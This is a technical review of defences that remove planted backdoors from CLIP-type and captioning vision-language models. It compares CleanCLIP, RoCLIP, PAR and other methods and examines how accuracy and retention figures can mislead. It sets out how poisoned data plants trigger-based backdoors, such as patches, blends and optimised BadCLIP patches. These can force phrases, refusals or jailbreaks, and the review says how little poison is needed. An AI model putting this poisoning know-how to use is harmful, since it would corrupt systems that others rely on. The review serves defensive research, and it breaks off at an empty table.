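# Removing backdoors from vision-language models without losing general capability in image classification and captioning

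## Vision-language models, backdoors and how a defence is scored

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some of these models match pictures to descriptions, which lets them classify photographs; others caption pictures or answer questions about them. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in such a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in one corner of the image. The model works as usual on all other images, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

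Removing a backdoor from a vision-language model is hard only because the model has to keep its other abilities. Otherwise, wiping its weights would be enough. People use these models for many tasks, most of which an attacker never targets, but studies of backdoor removal usually measure performance on the targeted task. This report asks whether a defence also preserves the abilities that the attacker did not target.

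### Two kinds of model

The best-known model of the matching kind is OpenAI's CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a many-dimensional space. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

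Contrastive training takes a batch of N image-text pairs and compares every image with every text, which gives N × N similarities. It raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to pick each image's caption from that many candidates.

The same comparison serves for classification. The user writes a short text for each class, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP assigns the image to the class whose text embedding lies closest to it:

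predicted class = the class with the largest cos(image embedding, class-text embedding)

Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images.

CLIP's abilities are broad but very uneven. Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a simple classifier trained on the features of an older image network, and CLIP scored higher on 16 of 27 datasets. It was more than 20 points ahead on car models and dishes of food, but more than 10 points behind on flower species and aircraft types, and it was weak at counting objects and reading satellite images. The ImageNet score, which defence papers on CLIP report most, therefore covers only a small part of what CLIP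 can do.

A captioning model has three parts in sequence. An image encoder turns the picture into features. A small module, the adapter, converts the features into "visual tokens", which are vectors of the kind that a language model uses for words. The language model takes in these tokens together with the user's instruction and writes its answer one token at a time. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the open model LLaVA, whose first version used a single matrix, W, as the adapter. Multiplying the image features by W gives vectors with the same dimension as word embeddings.

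LLaVA-1.5, a standard test subject in backdoor research, replaces the original LLaVA's projection matrix with a two-layer network. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that this small change improved the model in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. They joined a CLIP image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Because LLaVA contains CLIP's encoder, a fault in the encoder can also affect LLaVA.

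Qwen3-VL, used in the newer experiments, has a more elaborate adapter than LLaVA's. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a two-layer network merges each 2 × 2 block of features from the image encoder, SigLIP-2, into one visual token. A mechanism called DeepStack also takes features from three levels of the encoder, passes them through their own adapters, and adds the results inside the first three layers of the language model. Because of these structural differences, a defence that works on LLaVA's adapter may not work on Qwen3-VL's.

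The adapter gets so much attention because training it takes little compute. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat adapter-only fine-tuning as the normal way to adapt a vision-language model to a new task. They also assume that an attacker will leave the encoder and the language model alone, because both are public and anyone could compare a tampered copy with the original. Other researchers do not share this assumption.

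### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first study of backdoors in CLIP-type models. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify every image with a certain patch as a basketball. The attacker adds the patch to unrelated photographs, pairs them with captions that mention basketballs, and gets these pairs into web data that someone else will train on. The model learns to connect the patch with basketballs because they are the main thing the photographs and captions, respectively, have in common. Training could match the text and image in a poisoned pair by shifting the embedding of either one. The attacker wants the image embedding to shift, and using many different captions makes that the simpler change.

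An attacker needs to poison very little of the training data. Carlini and Terzis reached an attack success rate of about 50% with 300 poisoned images among the 3 million in the Conceptual Captions dataset, or 0.01%, and the poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on normal images. Pairs of images with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, against roughly 0.1 for ordinary images, because the patch largely outweighed the rest of the picture. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) puts the usual requirement for ordinary supervised classifiers at 1% to 10% of the data.

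Captioning models are normally poisoned during fine-tuning. The training data are triples of image, instruction and response, and a poisoned triple combines a triggered image with the response the attacker wants. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on these models, distinguishes two levels of attacker. A data-level attacker can only add poisoned triples to the data, which the victim then uses to train the model. A training-level attacker runs the fine-tuning, can change the loss function to preserve normal behaviour, and then releases the model.

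Seven attacks recur in the experiments. The first four on this list come from research on image classifiers.

- BadNet puts a small visible patch on the image.
- Blended lays a faint second image, or noise, over the whole picture.
- WaNet bends the picture slightly, in a way that people hardly notice.
- ISSBA hides an invisible signal in the image, and the signal differs from one image to the next.
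- BadCLIP uses a patch that the attacker has optimised against CLIP itself.
- TrojVLM uses a patch to make a captioning model slip the attacker's phrase into an otherwise sensible caption.
- VLOOD does the same with extra training terms that protect normal behaviour, and its designers meant it for attackers who lack data from the victim's task.

In the thesis *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025), lead author of TrojVLM and VLOOD, stresses that both attacks work without the original training data. Yang and colleagues did not test that feature of VLOOD, because they drew its poisoned samples from the normal training set. The same attack name can also refer to different triggers. Yang and colleagues' Blended trigger is a faint cartoon picture, while Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, use uniform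 noise, so the two papers' Blended results are for different attacks.

Attackers' goals vary more than this list suggests. *BackdoorVLM* covers five. In targeted refusal, the trigger makes the model decline to answer. In malicious injection, the model answers normally and then appends the attacker's text, such as an advertisement. A jailbreak switches off the model's safety constraints. Concept substitution makes the model name one thing as another in an otherwise fluent caption. Perceptual hijack makes it describe a different image that the attacker has chosen.

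In the benchmark, refusal backdoors were easier to plant than concept substitutions. With about 1% of the data poisoned and the Blended trigger, LLaVA-1.5 gave the attacker's refusal on 97.3% of triggered images but substituted the concept on only 70.2%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, the figures were 64.3% and 36.3%. The benchmark is also relevant to the assumption about adapters. At 5% poisoning, fine-tuning the image encoder alone planted a refusal backdoor that fired 99.8% of the time, and fine-tuning the language model alone planted one that fired 99.6% of the time.

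Tests of defences on captioning models are often much narrower. In Yang and colleagues' main experiments, all six attacks aim to make the model produce one phrase, "you have been hacked lol", either in place of the caption or somewhere inside it. The researchers say this set-up follows earlier work. A fixed phrase is easy to check for automatically, but it is also rigid and conspicuous, so a defence that removes it may not cope with a backdoor that quietly replaces one object with another in the caption. *BackdoorVLM* does not fill this gap because, by its own account, it lacks robust support for testing defences.

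### What the scores measure

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output, so a defender wants it near zero. For captions, Yang and colleagues count a success whenever the output contains the target phrase, ignoring capitals. An output that garbles the phrase would count as a failed attack, whatever else it contained. They test 512 images per setting. Zero successes in 512 is a strong result, but it is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

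ASR also has to be compared with a baseline. In the jailbreak test in *BackdoorVLM*, an unmodified LLaVA-1.5 complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests without a trigger, so a defended model that scored 35% would be back to normal.

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free images that a model classifies correctly. For captions there is no single right answer, and the usual measure is CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed to capture how closely a caption resembles what most people would write about the same image. The calculation first reduces words to their stems and lists every sequence of one, two, three and four words in the caption. Each sequence gets a weight:

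weight = (its share of the sequences in the caption) × log(all images ÷ images whose human captions contain it)

Sequences that turn up under nearly every picture, such as "a" or "on a", thus count for almost nothing, and "motorcycle" counts for a good deal. The weights form a vector for each sequence length n, and the score compares the candidate's vectors with those of the human captions:

CIDEr = average over n = 1, 2, 3, 4 of [average over the human captions of cos(candidate, human caption)]

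*Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) adopted a variant of CIDEr, called CIDEr-D, for the evaluation server of COCO, Microsoft's large collection of captioned photographs. CIDEr-D adds clipping and a length penalty, which make the score harder to game. Published CIDEr scores are scaled up and are not percentages, so values above 100 are common.

CIDEr rewards similarity to human captions, but Vedantam and colleagues noted that the most typical caption is often not the one people judge best. In *BackdoorVLM*, Qwen2.5-VL's CIDEr score on COCO rose from 37.6 before fine-tuning to about 138 afterwards, when the model contained a backdoor. Over the same step, its accuracy in answering questions about images fell from 83.1 to about 81.7. The model had mostly learned to write in the short style of COCO's captions. So when a defence includes some training on COCO captions, a rise in CIDEr may be partly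 or wholly due to style, and it can hide a real loss of capability.

Answer accuracy for questions about images follows a rule from *VQA* (2015). Ten people answer each question, and the model's answer earns

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer ÷ 3, 1)

so agreement with three people is worth full marks. The rule is lenient. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a review of the field, calculated that a system which answers "yes" to every yes/no question would score 71% on those questions, where one would hope for about 50%. The defence studies mostly use a later dataset, VQAv2, whose makers built it to reduce such shortcuts. Even so, a respectable average can hide a model that has fallen back on stock answers.

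### Retention, and what it is a share of

Papers often report how much performance a defence preserves as retention, which is performance after the defence divided by performance before it. The "before" figure can come from either the original model or the backdoored one, and the choice can change how well the defence appears to preserve performance.

In a hypothetical example, a model classifies 80% of images correctly until an attacker fine-tunes it to plant a backdoor, which lowers its accuracy to 75%. A defence then removes the backdoor and leaves accuracy at 72%. Retention is 72 ÷ 75 = 96% relative to the backdoored model, but 72 ÷ 80 = 90% relative to the original. The higher figure fairly reflects the accuracy lost to the defence itself, but it leaves out the attack's unrepaired damage, which also affects the model's users.

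Real cases show the same gap. Abdelraheem and colleagues backdoored a CLIP model, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 63.34% to 61.69%, and their defence lowered it further to 59.28%. That is a retention of 96% against the backdoored model, which is the comparison they make, and 94% against the original. Yang and colleagues report an extreme case in which the VLOOD attack left Qwen3-VL with a CIDEr score of 24.97, while the other attacks left it between 66 and 79. The defence brought the score to 25.03, which counts as full retention even though the attack had already badly damaged the model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that in practice nobody would deploy a model so visibly damaged.

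A defence can look better when the defended model is compared with the original model than with the backdoored one. In another experiment, Abdelraheem and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on SUN397, a set of photographs of scenes, and poisoned 3% of the data. Accuracy on that dataset rose from 61.46% to 74.43%, because the model learned from the clean 97%, and the defence then reduced it to 70.68%. This is 95% of the backdoored model's accuracy but 115% of the original's, so comparing only with the original would hide the loss. The most informative reference would be a model fine-tuned in the same way without the poison, which a researcher can train but a real defender normally does not have.

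### Three meanings of "capability is preserved"

All the retention figures so far describe clean performance on the attacked task, which means performance without triggers on the dataset where the attacker planted or aimed the backdoor. For a captioning model attacked through COCO captions, this is the CIDEr score on ordinary COCO images. It is the easiest thing to measure because the experimenters already have the data.

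Other-task performance is how well the model does on tasks for which neither the attack nor the defence used any data. For the same captioning model, that might be reading the text on a shop sign or answering a question about a diagram. Many defences involve further training, which can erase skills that the new training data do not exercise. This is known as catastrophic forgetting. A defence that retrains on COCO captions could keep or raise the COCO score while the model gets worse at nearly everything else, and the standard results table would not show the decline.

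An ASR of zero means that the attacker's output has gone, but not that the model now answers correctly on triggered images. If a triggered photograph of a motorcycle used to yield the attacker's phrase and now yields a caption about a surfer, the defence still gets a perfect ASR. Measuring correctness requires scoring the triggered images against their true labels or human captions. Yang and colleagues print a few sample outputs in which the repaired model correctly describes a triggered photograph of a motorcycle, but the CIDEr scores in their main results come only from clean images.

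Papers on CLIP sometimes use the term "image-captioning" for experiments in which no model writes a caption. Abdelraheem and colleagues, for example, report results on "large-scale image-captioning tasks". They planted backdoors by training CLIP on 500,000 image-caption pairs, then measured clean accuracy and ASR by classifying ImageNet photographs. CLIP has no language model to write captions. Such experiments test classification after training on captions, so they don't directly show whether a defence would preserve the fluency or accuracy of a model that generates text.

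### When a defender can act

A defender may step in during training, after it, or when the model is in use, and each position comes with different resources.

During training, the defender controls the process but cannot trust the data, because poisoned examples are mixed in with clean ones and the trigger is unknown. One option is to find and remove the poisoned examples beforehand. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports that existing detection methods, built for supervised learning, can fail on CLIP, where as few as one example in ten thousand may be poisoned. Another option is to leave the poisoned examples in and change the training so that the model does not learn the backdoor. A company that fine-tunes a public model on outside data is in this defender's position, though it at least has the pretrained weights it started from.

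After training, the defender has a suspect model and tries to repair it. Repair methods differ widely in what they assume the defender has. In the comparison by Abdelraheem and colleagues, the clean-data defences for CLIP each used 100,000 clean image-caption pairs. Yang and colleagues use 64 clean examples, but they also need the pretrained weights to compute the weight update, which is the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning. The most generous assumption is that the defender knows the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues distinguish the case where the defender already has examples with the true trigger from the case where the defender has only clean data and must first use it to reconstruct something that acts like the trigger.

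A defender working at the point of use inspects or alters each query as it arrives, without changing the model's weights. This requires no retraining and, in principle, can be done without the pretrained weights or knowledge of the trigger. However, it adds computation to every query, and the backdoor remains in the model for anyone who runs it without the protection.

Access to pretrained weights is a modest requirement for LLaVA or Qwen3-VL, because anyone can download them. Such access doesn't help in the case Carlini and Terzis described, where the web data was poisoned from the beginning, because a model trained from scratch on that data has no earlier clean version to compare it with.

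## Experiments that retrain CLIP on clean image-caption pairs

A defender who has no clean earlier copy of a CLIP model can still train the suspect model further on image-caption pairs that contain no trigger. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) reports that this takes two to three orders of magnitude fewer resources than training a new model from scratch. The defender needs a supply of trustworthy pairs but does not need to know the trigger.

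### How more training can erase a backdoor

Retraining on clean pairs relies on catastrophic forgetting to remove the backdoor. The pairs never show the trigger, so nothing in the new training maintains its link to the attacker's label. But fine-tuning can also weaken other knowledge that the new data rarely use, such as how to recognize satellite images or aircraft types, which are scarce in a modest set of captioned web pictures.

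Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't always remove a backdoor, though. A good repair keeps the model's error on clean images low and makes it fail at the attacker's task, but ordinary fine-tuning aims only for the first. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked both errors while image classifiers with four different backdoors trained on clean data. In every case except BadNet, the classifiers stayed good at the attacker's task throughout, stuck in what the paper calls a "backdoor region". These experiments didn't use CLIP, but the same problem arises with it. A backdoored CLIP already matches clean images to clean captions well, so further training on clean pairs does little to change it.

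### CleanCLIP

The best-known answer to this problem comes from Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*. Their method keeps CLIP's usual contrastive loss and adds a second loss that ignores the pairing of images with captions. For every image in the batch it makes a distorted copy, with altered colours or geometry, and for every caption a reworded copy. The model then has to match each image to its own distorted copy and each caption to its own reworded copy:

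CleanCLIP loss = λ₁ × contrastive loss + λ₂ × within-modality loss

within-modality loss = −½ × average over j of [log( s(image j, copy of image j) ÷ Σₖ s(image j, copy of image k) ) + log( s(text j, copy of text j) ÷ Σₖ s(text j, copy of text k) )]

Here s(a, b) = exp(cos(a, b) ÷ t), where t is a learned temperature. Each fraction approaches 1 when an image or text is much closer to its own copy than to copies of others in the batch. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1 by default.

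The backdoor depends on the pairing of images with captions, but the within-modality loss never compares an image with a text. It trains the image encoder to represent what is in the picture, which should move the embedding of a dog photograph with the trigger patch back towards that of the same photograph without the patch.

Bansal and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions, 1,500 of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned it on 100,000 clean pairs. Before fine-tuning, the model poisoned with the BadNet attack had 19.06% accuracy on ImageNet and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.94%. Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone gave 18.49% accuracy and left the ASR at 99.8%. The within-modality loss alone cut the ASR to 0.9%, but accuracy fell to 13.05%. Using both losses gave 18.10% accuracy and an ASR of 10.46%.

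Distances between embeddings fit this account. The researchers measured how far adding the Blended trigger moves an image's embedding, calculating distance as 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. The distance was 0.4 in a model without a backdoor and 1.62 in the backdoored one. According to slides on the same work by Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, contrastive fine-tuning reduced the distance only to 1.58, while CleanCLIP reduced it to 0.57.

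A model with 19% accuracy has little general knowledge to lose, so these results are weak evidence about how much a useful model would retain. In one further test, Bansal and colleagues used OpenAI's own CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, an older type of image network. After a BadNet attack, this model had 58.4% accuracy and an ASR of 94.6%. CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs reduced accuracy to 57% and ASR to 17%. For this model, they lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, to one tenth of their usual value.

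CleanCLIP's success also depends on the model's pre-training objective. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) tried to clean models trained on 3 million and 6 million pairs under several objectives. Backdoors were harder to remove from models whose objectives produced higher zero-shot accuracy, even with extensive tuning of CleanCLIP. The stronger objective combined the contrastive loss with a within-modality loss similar to CleanCLIP's. A plausible explanation is that pre-training has already reduced this loss, so training on it again changes the weights little. A defender who downloads a model may not know which objective its makers used.

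### Changing the captions

RoCLIP, introduced in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), is a method for training on data that may still contain poison. At intervals, it pairs each image with the most similar caption from a changing pool instead of its own caption, and likewise pairs each caption with the most similar image from a changing pool. On those steps, a triggered image is not paired with the attacker's caption. In a small test with 100,000 training pairs, 90 of them poisoned with Blended triggers, RoCLIP held the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.33%.

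That reasoning does not apply well to repair. A clean dataset has no planted captions to separate from their images, so re-matching mostly replaces accurate captions with less accurate ones. Singh and colleagues therefore let RoCLIP fine-tune on the poisoned data, as it was designed to do, but it still performed badly. On a ResNet-50 CLIP with a noise patch as the trigger, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 47.4% and the ASR was still 75.1%.

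*CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) aims to counter BadCLIP, the attack whose patch is optimised against CLIP itself. Most attacks make the model group triggered images in a separate cluster, which CleanCLIP can break up, but BadCLIP places them among the genuine images of the target class. CleanerCLIP's defence is to add altered captions for a small share of the clean data. For the caption "a brown dog chasing a ball", one new version keeps the core meaning ("dog chasing ball") and another swaps in a wrong adjective, verb or noun ("dog chasing lamp"). An extra loss draws the image towards the true version and away from the false one, which is meant to disrupt any link the attacker has built between image features and particular words.

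After the BadCLIP attack on a ResNet-50 model, the attack success rate was 69.87% with CleanCLIP and 17.85% with CleanerCLIP. Accuracy fell from 58.77% after the attack to 52.61% with CleanCLIP and 51.29% with CleanerCLIP. The two methods were closer on simpler attacks. For BadNet, the attack success rate was 1.88% with CleanCLIP and 0.45% with CleanerCLIP, and accuracy was practically the same.

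Xun and colleagues' tests favored CleanerCLIP in two ways. They altered 3,000 captions per round against BadCLIP but 1,000 against the other attacks, and a real defender doesn't know which attack to expect. This matters little, because going from 50 altered captions to 3,000 lowered accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so a defender could always use the larger number. The defender's data also came from the same 500,000 pairs as the attacker's, which is a bigger advantage.

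### Perturb and Recover

Singh and colleagues suspected that CleanCLIP works mainly when the trigger looks like one of the distortions it applies to images. The usual BadNet and Blended triggers are random noise, so the team replaced the noise with coloured stripes, faint triangles or the word "Watermarked". On a ResNet-50 model, the attack success rate (ASR) after CleanCLIP was 62.3% with a striped patch and 14.5% with a noise patch. Multiplying the weight of the within-modality loss by up to 1,000 lowered accuracy but hardly changed the ASR.

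By contrast, Bansal and colleagues had found that more weight on that loss steadily reduced the ASR when the trigger was a noise overlay. The type of trigger probably explains the difference. When Singh and colleagues added stripes to CleanCLIP's distortions, the ASR fell from 61.8% to 0.1% for a striped overlay, but only from 42.4% to 34.6% for the text overlay.

Their own method, Perturb and Recover (PAR), does without heavy distortions. It pushes the model away from its poisoned state while the contrastive loss holds on to normal performance:

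PAR loss = contrastive loss − ½ × (D_image + D_text)

D_image is the average squared distance between the embeddings that the current model and the poisoned model give to the same clean images, and D_text is the same measure for captions. Each term drops out of the loss when it exceeds a threshold, τ = 2.15, and returns if it falls back below it. When both terms have dropped out, only the contrastive loss is active.

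The threshold requires the embeddings to move far. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so a value of 2.15 means an average cosine of about −0.08, which puts an ordinary photograph's new embedding slightly more than a right angle from its old one. CLIP can still classify images because classification depends only on the angles between image and text embeddings, and both encoders move. But a search index of stored image embeddings, for example, would be useless until rebuilt with the new model. Singh and colleagues reject some older defences partly because those defences would change CLIP's embedding, although PAR also changes it by design.

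PAR removed more of the backdoor than CleanCLIP in all the ImageNet comparisons, usually at similar accuracy. For the striped overlay on the ResNet-50 model, PAR reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.1% with 53.5% accuracy, while CleanCLIP had an ASR of 61.8% with 53.1% accuracy. The striped patch was harder to remove, and PAR left an ASR of 42.4%. On ViT-L/14, a much larger CLIP model with a transformer as its image encoder, PAR eliminated the striped-patch backdoor, while CleanCLIP left an ASR of 84.5%. But PAR reduced accuracy more on this model, from 73.5% to 65.8%, while CleanCLIP reduced it to 68.7%.

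In a control experiment to separate the effect of PAR from that of the backdoor, Singh and colleagues applied PAR to a ResNet-50 CLIP that had no backdoor, and accuracy fell from 59.6% to 54.3%. Poisoned models lose about as much, so a defender who treats a model on suspicion alone gives up the same accuracy even if the model is clean. Repeated repairs also seem to cause further losses. When the researchers poisoned a repaired model again and ran PAR a second time, the ASR returned to 0.1%, but accuracy had fallen from 58.6% in the first poisoned model to 53.5% after one repair and 48.2% after two.

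### The 2025 rerun

In October 2025, Abdelraheem and colleagues reran several of these defences to compare them with TBAR, their own method, which subtracts the backdoor from the model's weights. They backdoored ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14 with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000, then fine-tuned on 100,000 clean pairs. The comparison included CleanCLIP, RoCLIP and fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone. Each cell below gives ImageNet accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), in percent.

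| Model and attack | Backdoored | Contrastive loss alone | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, BadNet | 61.69 / 84.48 | 51.41 / 13.72 | 50.02 / 47.91 | 51.41 / 4.11 |
| ViT-B/32, Blended | 61.39 / 99.67 | 51.77 / 2.01 | 51.84 / 6.40 | 51.02 / 0.05 |
| ViT-B/32, WaNet | 61.32 / 93.12 | 51.58 / 0.05 | 48.26 / 0.04 | 51.09 / 0.04 |
| ViT-L/14, BadNet | 74.89 / 99.93 | 69.65 / 58.04 | 72.14 / 97.56 | 68.99 / 1.38 |
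| ViT-L/14, Blended | 74.76 / 99.94 | 69.26 / 14.28 | 71.17 / 76.69 | 69.29 / 0.27 |
| ViT-L/14, WaNet | 74.76 / 99.80 | 70.73 / 37.74 | 73.89 / 88.80 | 70.63 / 0.07 |
| ViT-L/14, BadCLIP | 74.83 / 99.97 | 71.16 / 93.31 | 73.60 / 99.28 | 70.56 / 73.63 |

CleanCLIP removed the three older backdoors almost completely. It lowered the small model's accuracy by about ten percentage points, and for BadNet the model kept 83% of the accuracy it had when backdoored. The large model lost four to six points and kept 92% for BadNet. RoCLIP preserved the large model's accuracy best, mainly because it changed the model so little. Three of the four backdoors still worked on more than 88% of triggered images.

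BadCLIP survived all three defences on ViT-L/14. CleanCLIP's 73.63% was the lowest ASR, and it still took more than four points of accuracy.

CleanCLIP's second loss clearly helps remove the backdoor from ViT-L/14 attacked with BadNet. CleanCLIP's accuracy was within one percentage point of plain contrastive fine-tuning's, but its attack success rate (ASR) was 1.38% instead of 58.04%. Singh and colleagues argue that CleanCLIP removes backdoors only by badly damaging the original model. That fits their results with striped patches but not this result, where the trigger was a patch of noise.

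### Where the ten points went

The small model's accuracy fell ten points, to exactly 51.41%, both with CleanCLIP and with contrastive fine-tuning that left out CleanCLIP's extra loss. This suggests that the drop came from something common to both runs, which used the same data, learning rate and number of epochs (full passes through the data).

Noisy captions can't be the whole explanation either. The attack also fine-tuned CLIP on Conceptual Captions, using five times as many pairs as the defence, and the model lost only 1.65 points. The attack made about 39,000 weight updates and the defence about 15,600, but the defence used a learning rate ten times higher and went over its smaller set of pairs ten times.

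That learning rate was the one that Bansal and colleagues recommended for their small model trained from scratch. For OpenAI's CLIP they had used a tenth of it. Other studies chose other settings, and their results for CleanCLIP against a BadNet noise patch differ accordingly:

| Run | Model | Clean pairs | Learning rate | Accuracy before and after (%) | ASR left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 250,000 | 0.000001 | 58.4 → 57.0 | 17 |
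| Xun and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 500,000 | 0.0000045 | 59.3 → 52.6 | 1.9 |
| Singh and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 250,000 | 0.00002 | 57.5 → 53.0 | 14.5 |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 250,000 | 0.00002 | 59.6 → 55.1 | 6.4 |
| Abdelraheem and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 100,000 | 0.00001 | 61.7 → 51.4 | 4.1 |

The two ViT-B/32 rows are the closest match. Both runs used the same method against the same kind of attack and removed similar amounts of the backdoor, but Singh and colleagues' run lost 4.5 points and the other lost 10.3. Part of this gap arose because Singh and colleagues' attack had already done more damage before retraining. Measured from the original model's 63.3%, the losses are 8.2 and 11.9 points. Better settings or more data might have prevented the remaining difference of almost four points.

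Singh and colleagues also varied CleanCLIP's settings one at a time, on the ResNet-50 model with the striped patch. The backdoored model started at 57.6% accuracy and 99.8% ASR. Five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001 gave 55.5% accuracy and 89.1% ASR. Doubling the rate gave 53.0% and 62.3%, and tripling it gave 49.8% and 16.8%. Ten epochs at the doubled rate gave 49.7% and 33.0%. Raising the learning rate or the number of epochs therefore lowered both accuracy and ASR. A rerun with a lower rate or fewer epochs would have made CleanCLIP look better at preserving capability and probably worse at removing the backdoor.

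More clean data may ease this trade-off. With PAR and the striped patch, increasing the clean data from 100,000 to 250,000 pairs raised accuracy from 48.8% to 53.0% and lowered ASR from 56.0% to 42.4%. Bansal and colleagues had found no such benefit for accuracy, which averaged about 18.5% with either 10,000 or 100,000 pairs. But their model was trained only on Conceptual Captions, so fine-tuning it on more of the same data could hardly overwrite other knowledge. Fine-tuning can overwrite far more in OpenAI's CLIP, because it was trained on 400 million pairs and the defence retrains it on a narrow sample.

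CleanCLIP's settings affect its results against BadCLIP just as strongly. The BadCLIP paper reports that CleanCLIP left an ASR of 89.6% on a ResNet-50 model. Singh and colleagues retuned CleanCLIP on that model and got 40.1% at nearly the same accuracy. An ASR for CleanCLIP against BadCLIP therefore means little without the learning rate and number of epochs.

These studies include no plot of accuracy against ASR for CleanCLIP on a ViT-B/32 across a range of learning rates and dataset sizes, so we can't say exactly how much of the ten-point loss is avoidable. Some of it is probably unavoidable, since every run in the table that brought the ASR below 15% also reduced accuracy by at least four points.

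### What one accuracy score can show

Neither the attack nor the clean-data fine-tuning in these experiments used ImageNet photographs, so a ten-point fall on ImageNet is good evidence that the model has lost some general capability. A stable score is much weaker evidence that the model has kept its general capability, because ImageNet tests only image classification.

PAR's results on SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, show that ImageNet accuracy can miss damage to retrieval. After an attack with the text overlay, the model scored 69.3% on ImageNet when cleaned with PAR and 68.4% with CleanCLIP, so PAR looks slightly better at preserving capability. Singh and colleagues also measured retrieval on COCO, which is how often the model ranks one of an image's own captions among its top five. The backdoored model scored 85.1%, compared with 79.9% after CleanCLIP and 72.7% after PAR. The researchers had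 not tuned PAR's threshold for SigLIP, which may explain the drop.

Whether cleaning with synthetic data appears to harm a model more than cleaning with real data can depend on the benchmark. When Singh and colleagues ran PAR on a ViT-B/32 with 250,000 synthetic image-caption pairs instead of real ones, ImageNet accuracy after cleaning was lower (50.0% instead of 54.4%), but COCO retrieval was higher (71.0% instead of 69.5%). Abdelraheem and colleagues also found that clean-data fine-tuning caused quite uneven damage across SUN397 and CIFAR100.

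Accuracy on a benchmark can rise while the model becomes less general. Bansal and colleagues removed the BadNet backdoor from an image encoder by fine-tuning it on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 19.06% before fine-tuning, using zero-shot classification, and 40.86% afterwards, using a classifier trained on ImageNet itself. Because the two figures come from different kinds of classification, their ratio doesn't measure how much capability the model retained.

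Singh and colleagues also tested whether repaired models rank one of an image's own captions first when the image contains the trigger. After PAR treated the ResNet-50 model backdoored with the striped overlay, the attacker's caption appeared among the top five for only 5% of triggered images. The model ranked a correct caption first for 44.0% of clean images but only 27.9% of triggered ones. The stripes make up only 3% of the blend, so they are very unlikely to have hidden the picture.

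## Experiments that tune prompts or reconstruct the trigger in CLIP

Researchers have tried two approaches meant to damage CLIP less than retraining on clean pairs does. Some freeze the weights and train a small set of extra inputs, called prompts. Others estimate the trigger, then change only the parts of the model that respond to it.

Most of these defenses also tune on ImageNet images instead of captioned web images, so a stable ImageNet score is even weaker evidence that the model has kept its general abilities.

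### Visual prompts that repel the old features

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and passes one vector per patch, plus a summary vector, through a series of layers. Visual prompt tuning adds a few extra vectors alongside these. Training adjusts only the extra vectors, and the user then attaches them to every image.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, noticed that slight noise or blur moves CLIP's deeper features much more than those of a transformer trained only on ImageNet. They think CLIP has learned many features from web data that don't help with ImageNet classes, and that triggers work through these. Their method, RVPT, trains visual prompts to suppress such features:

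RVPT loss = classification loss + 2 × average over layers of cos(feature with prompts, original feature)

The second term falls as the features move away from those of the backdoored model. The classification loss rises if the model can no longer tell the labelled photographs apart. Training with both should keep the features that classification needs and remove the rest, including the response to the trigger. PAR uses a similar term, but applies it to the final embeddings and trains all the weights.

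In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a ViT-B/32 and 16 labelled photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The prompts had about 340,000 trainable parameters, equal to 0.27% of CLIP's total. Training took 45 minutes, compared with nearly four hours for CleanCLIP. They also added the repelling term to whole-model fine-tuning, which shows how much of the effect comes from the prompts. Each cell gives the percentage ImageNet accuracy and then the attack success rate (ASR) after the BadCLIP attack.

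| What the defender trained | Without the repelling term | With the repelling term |
|---|---|---|
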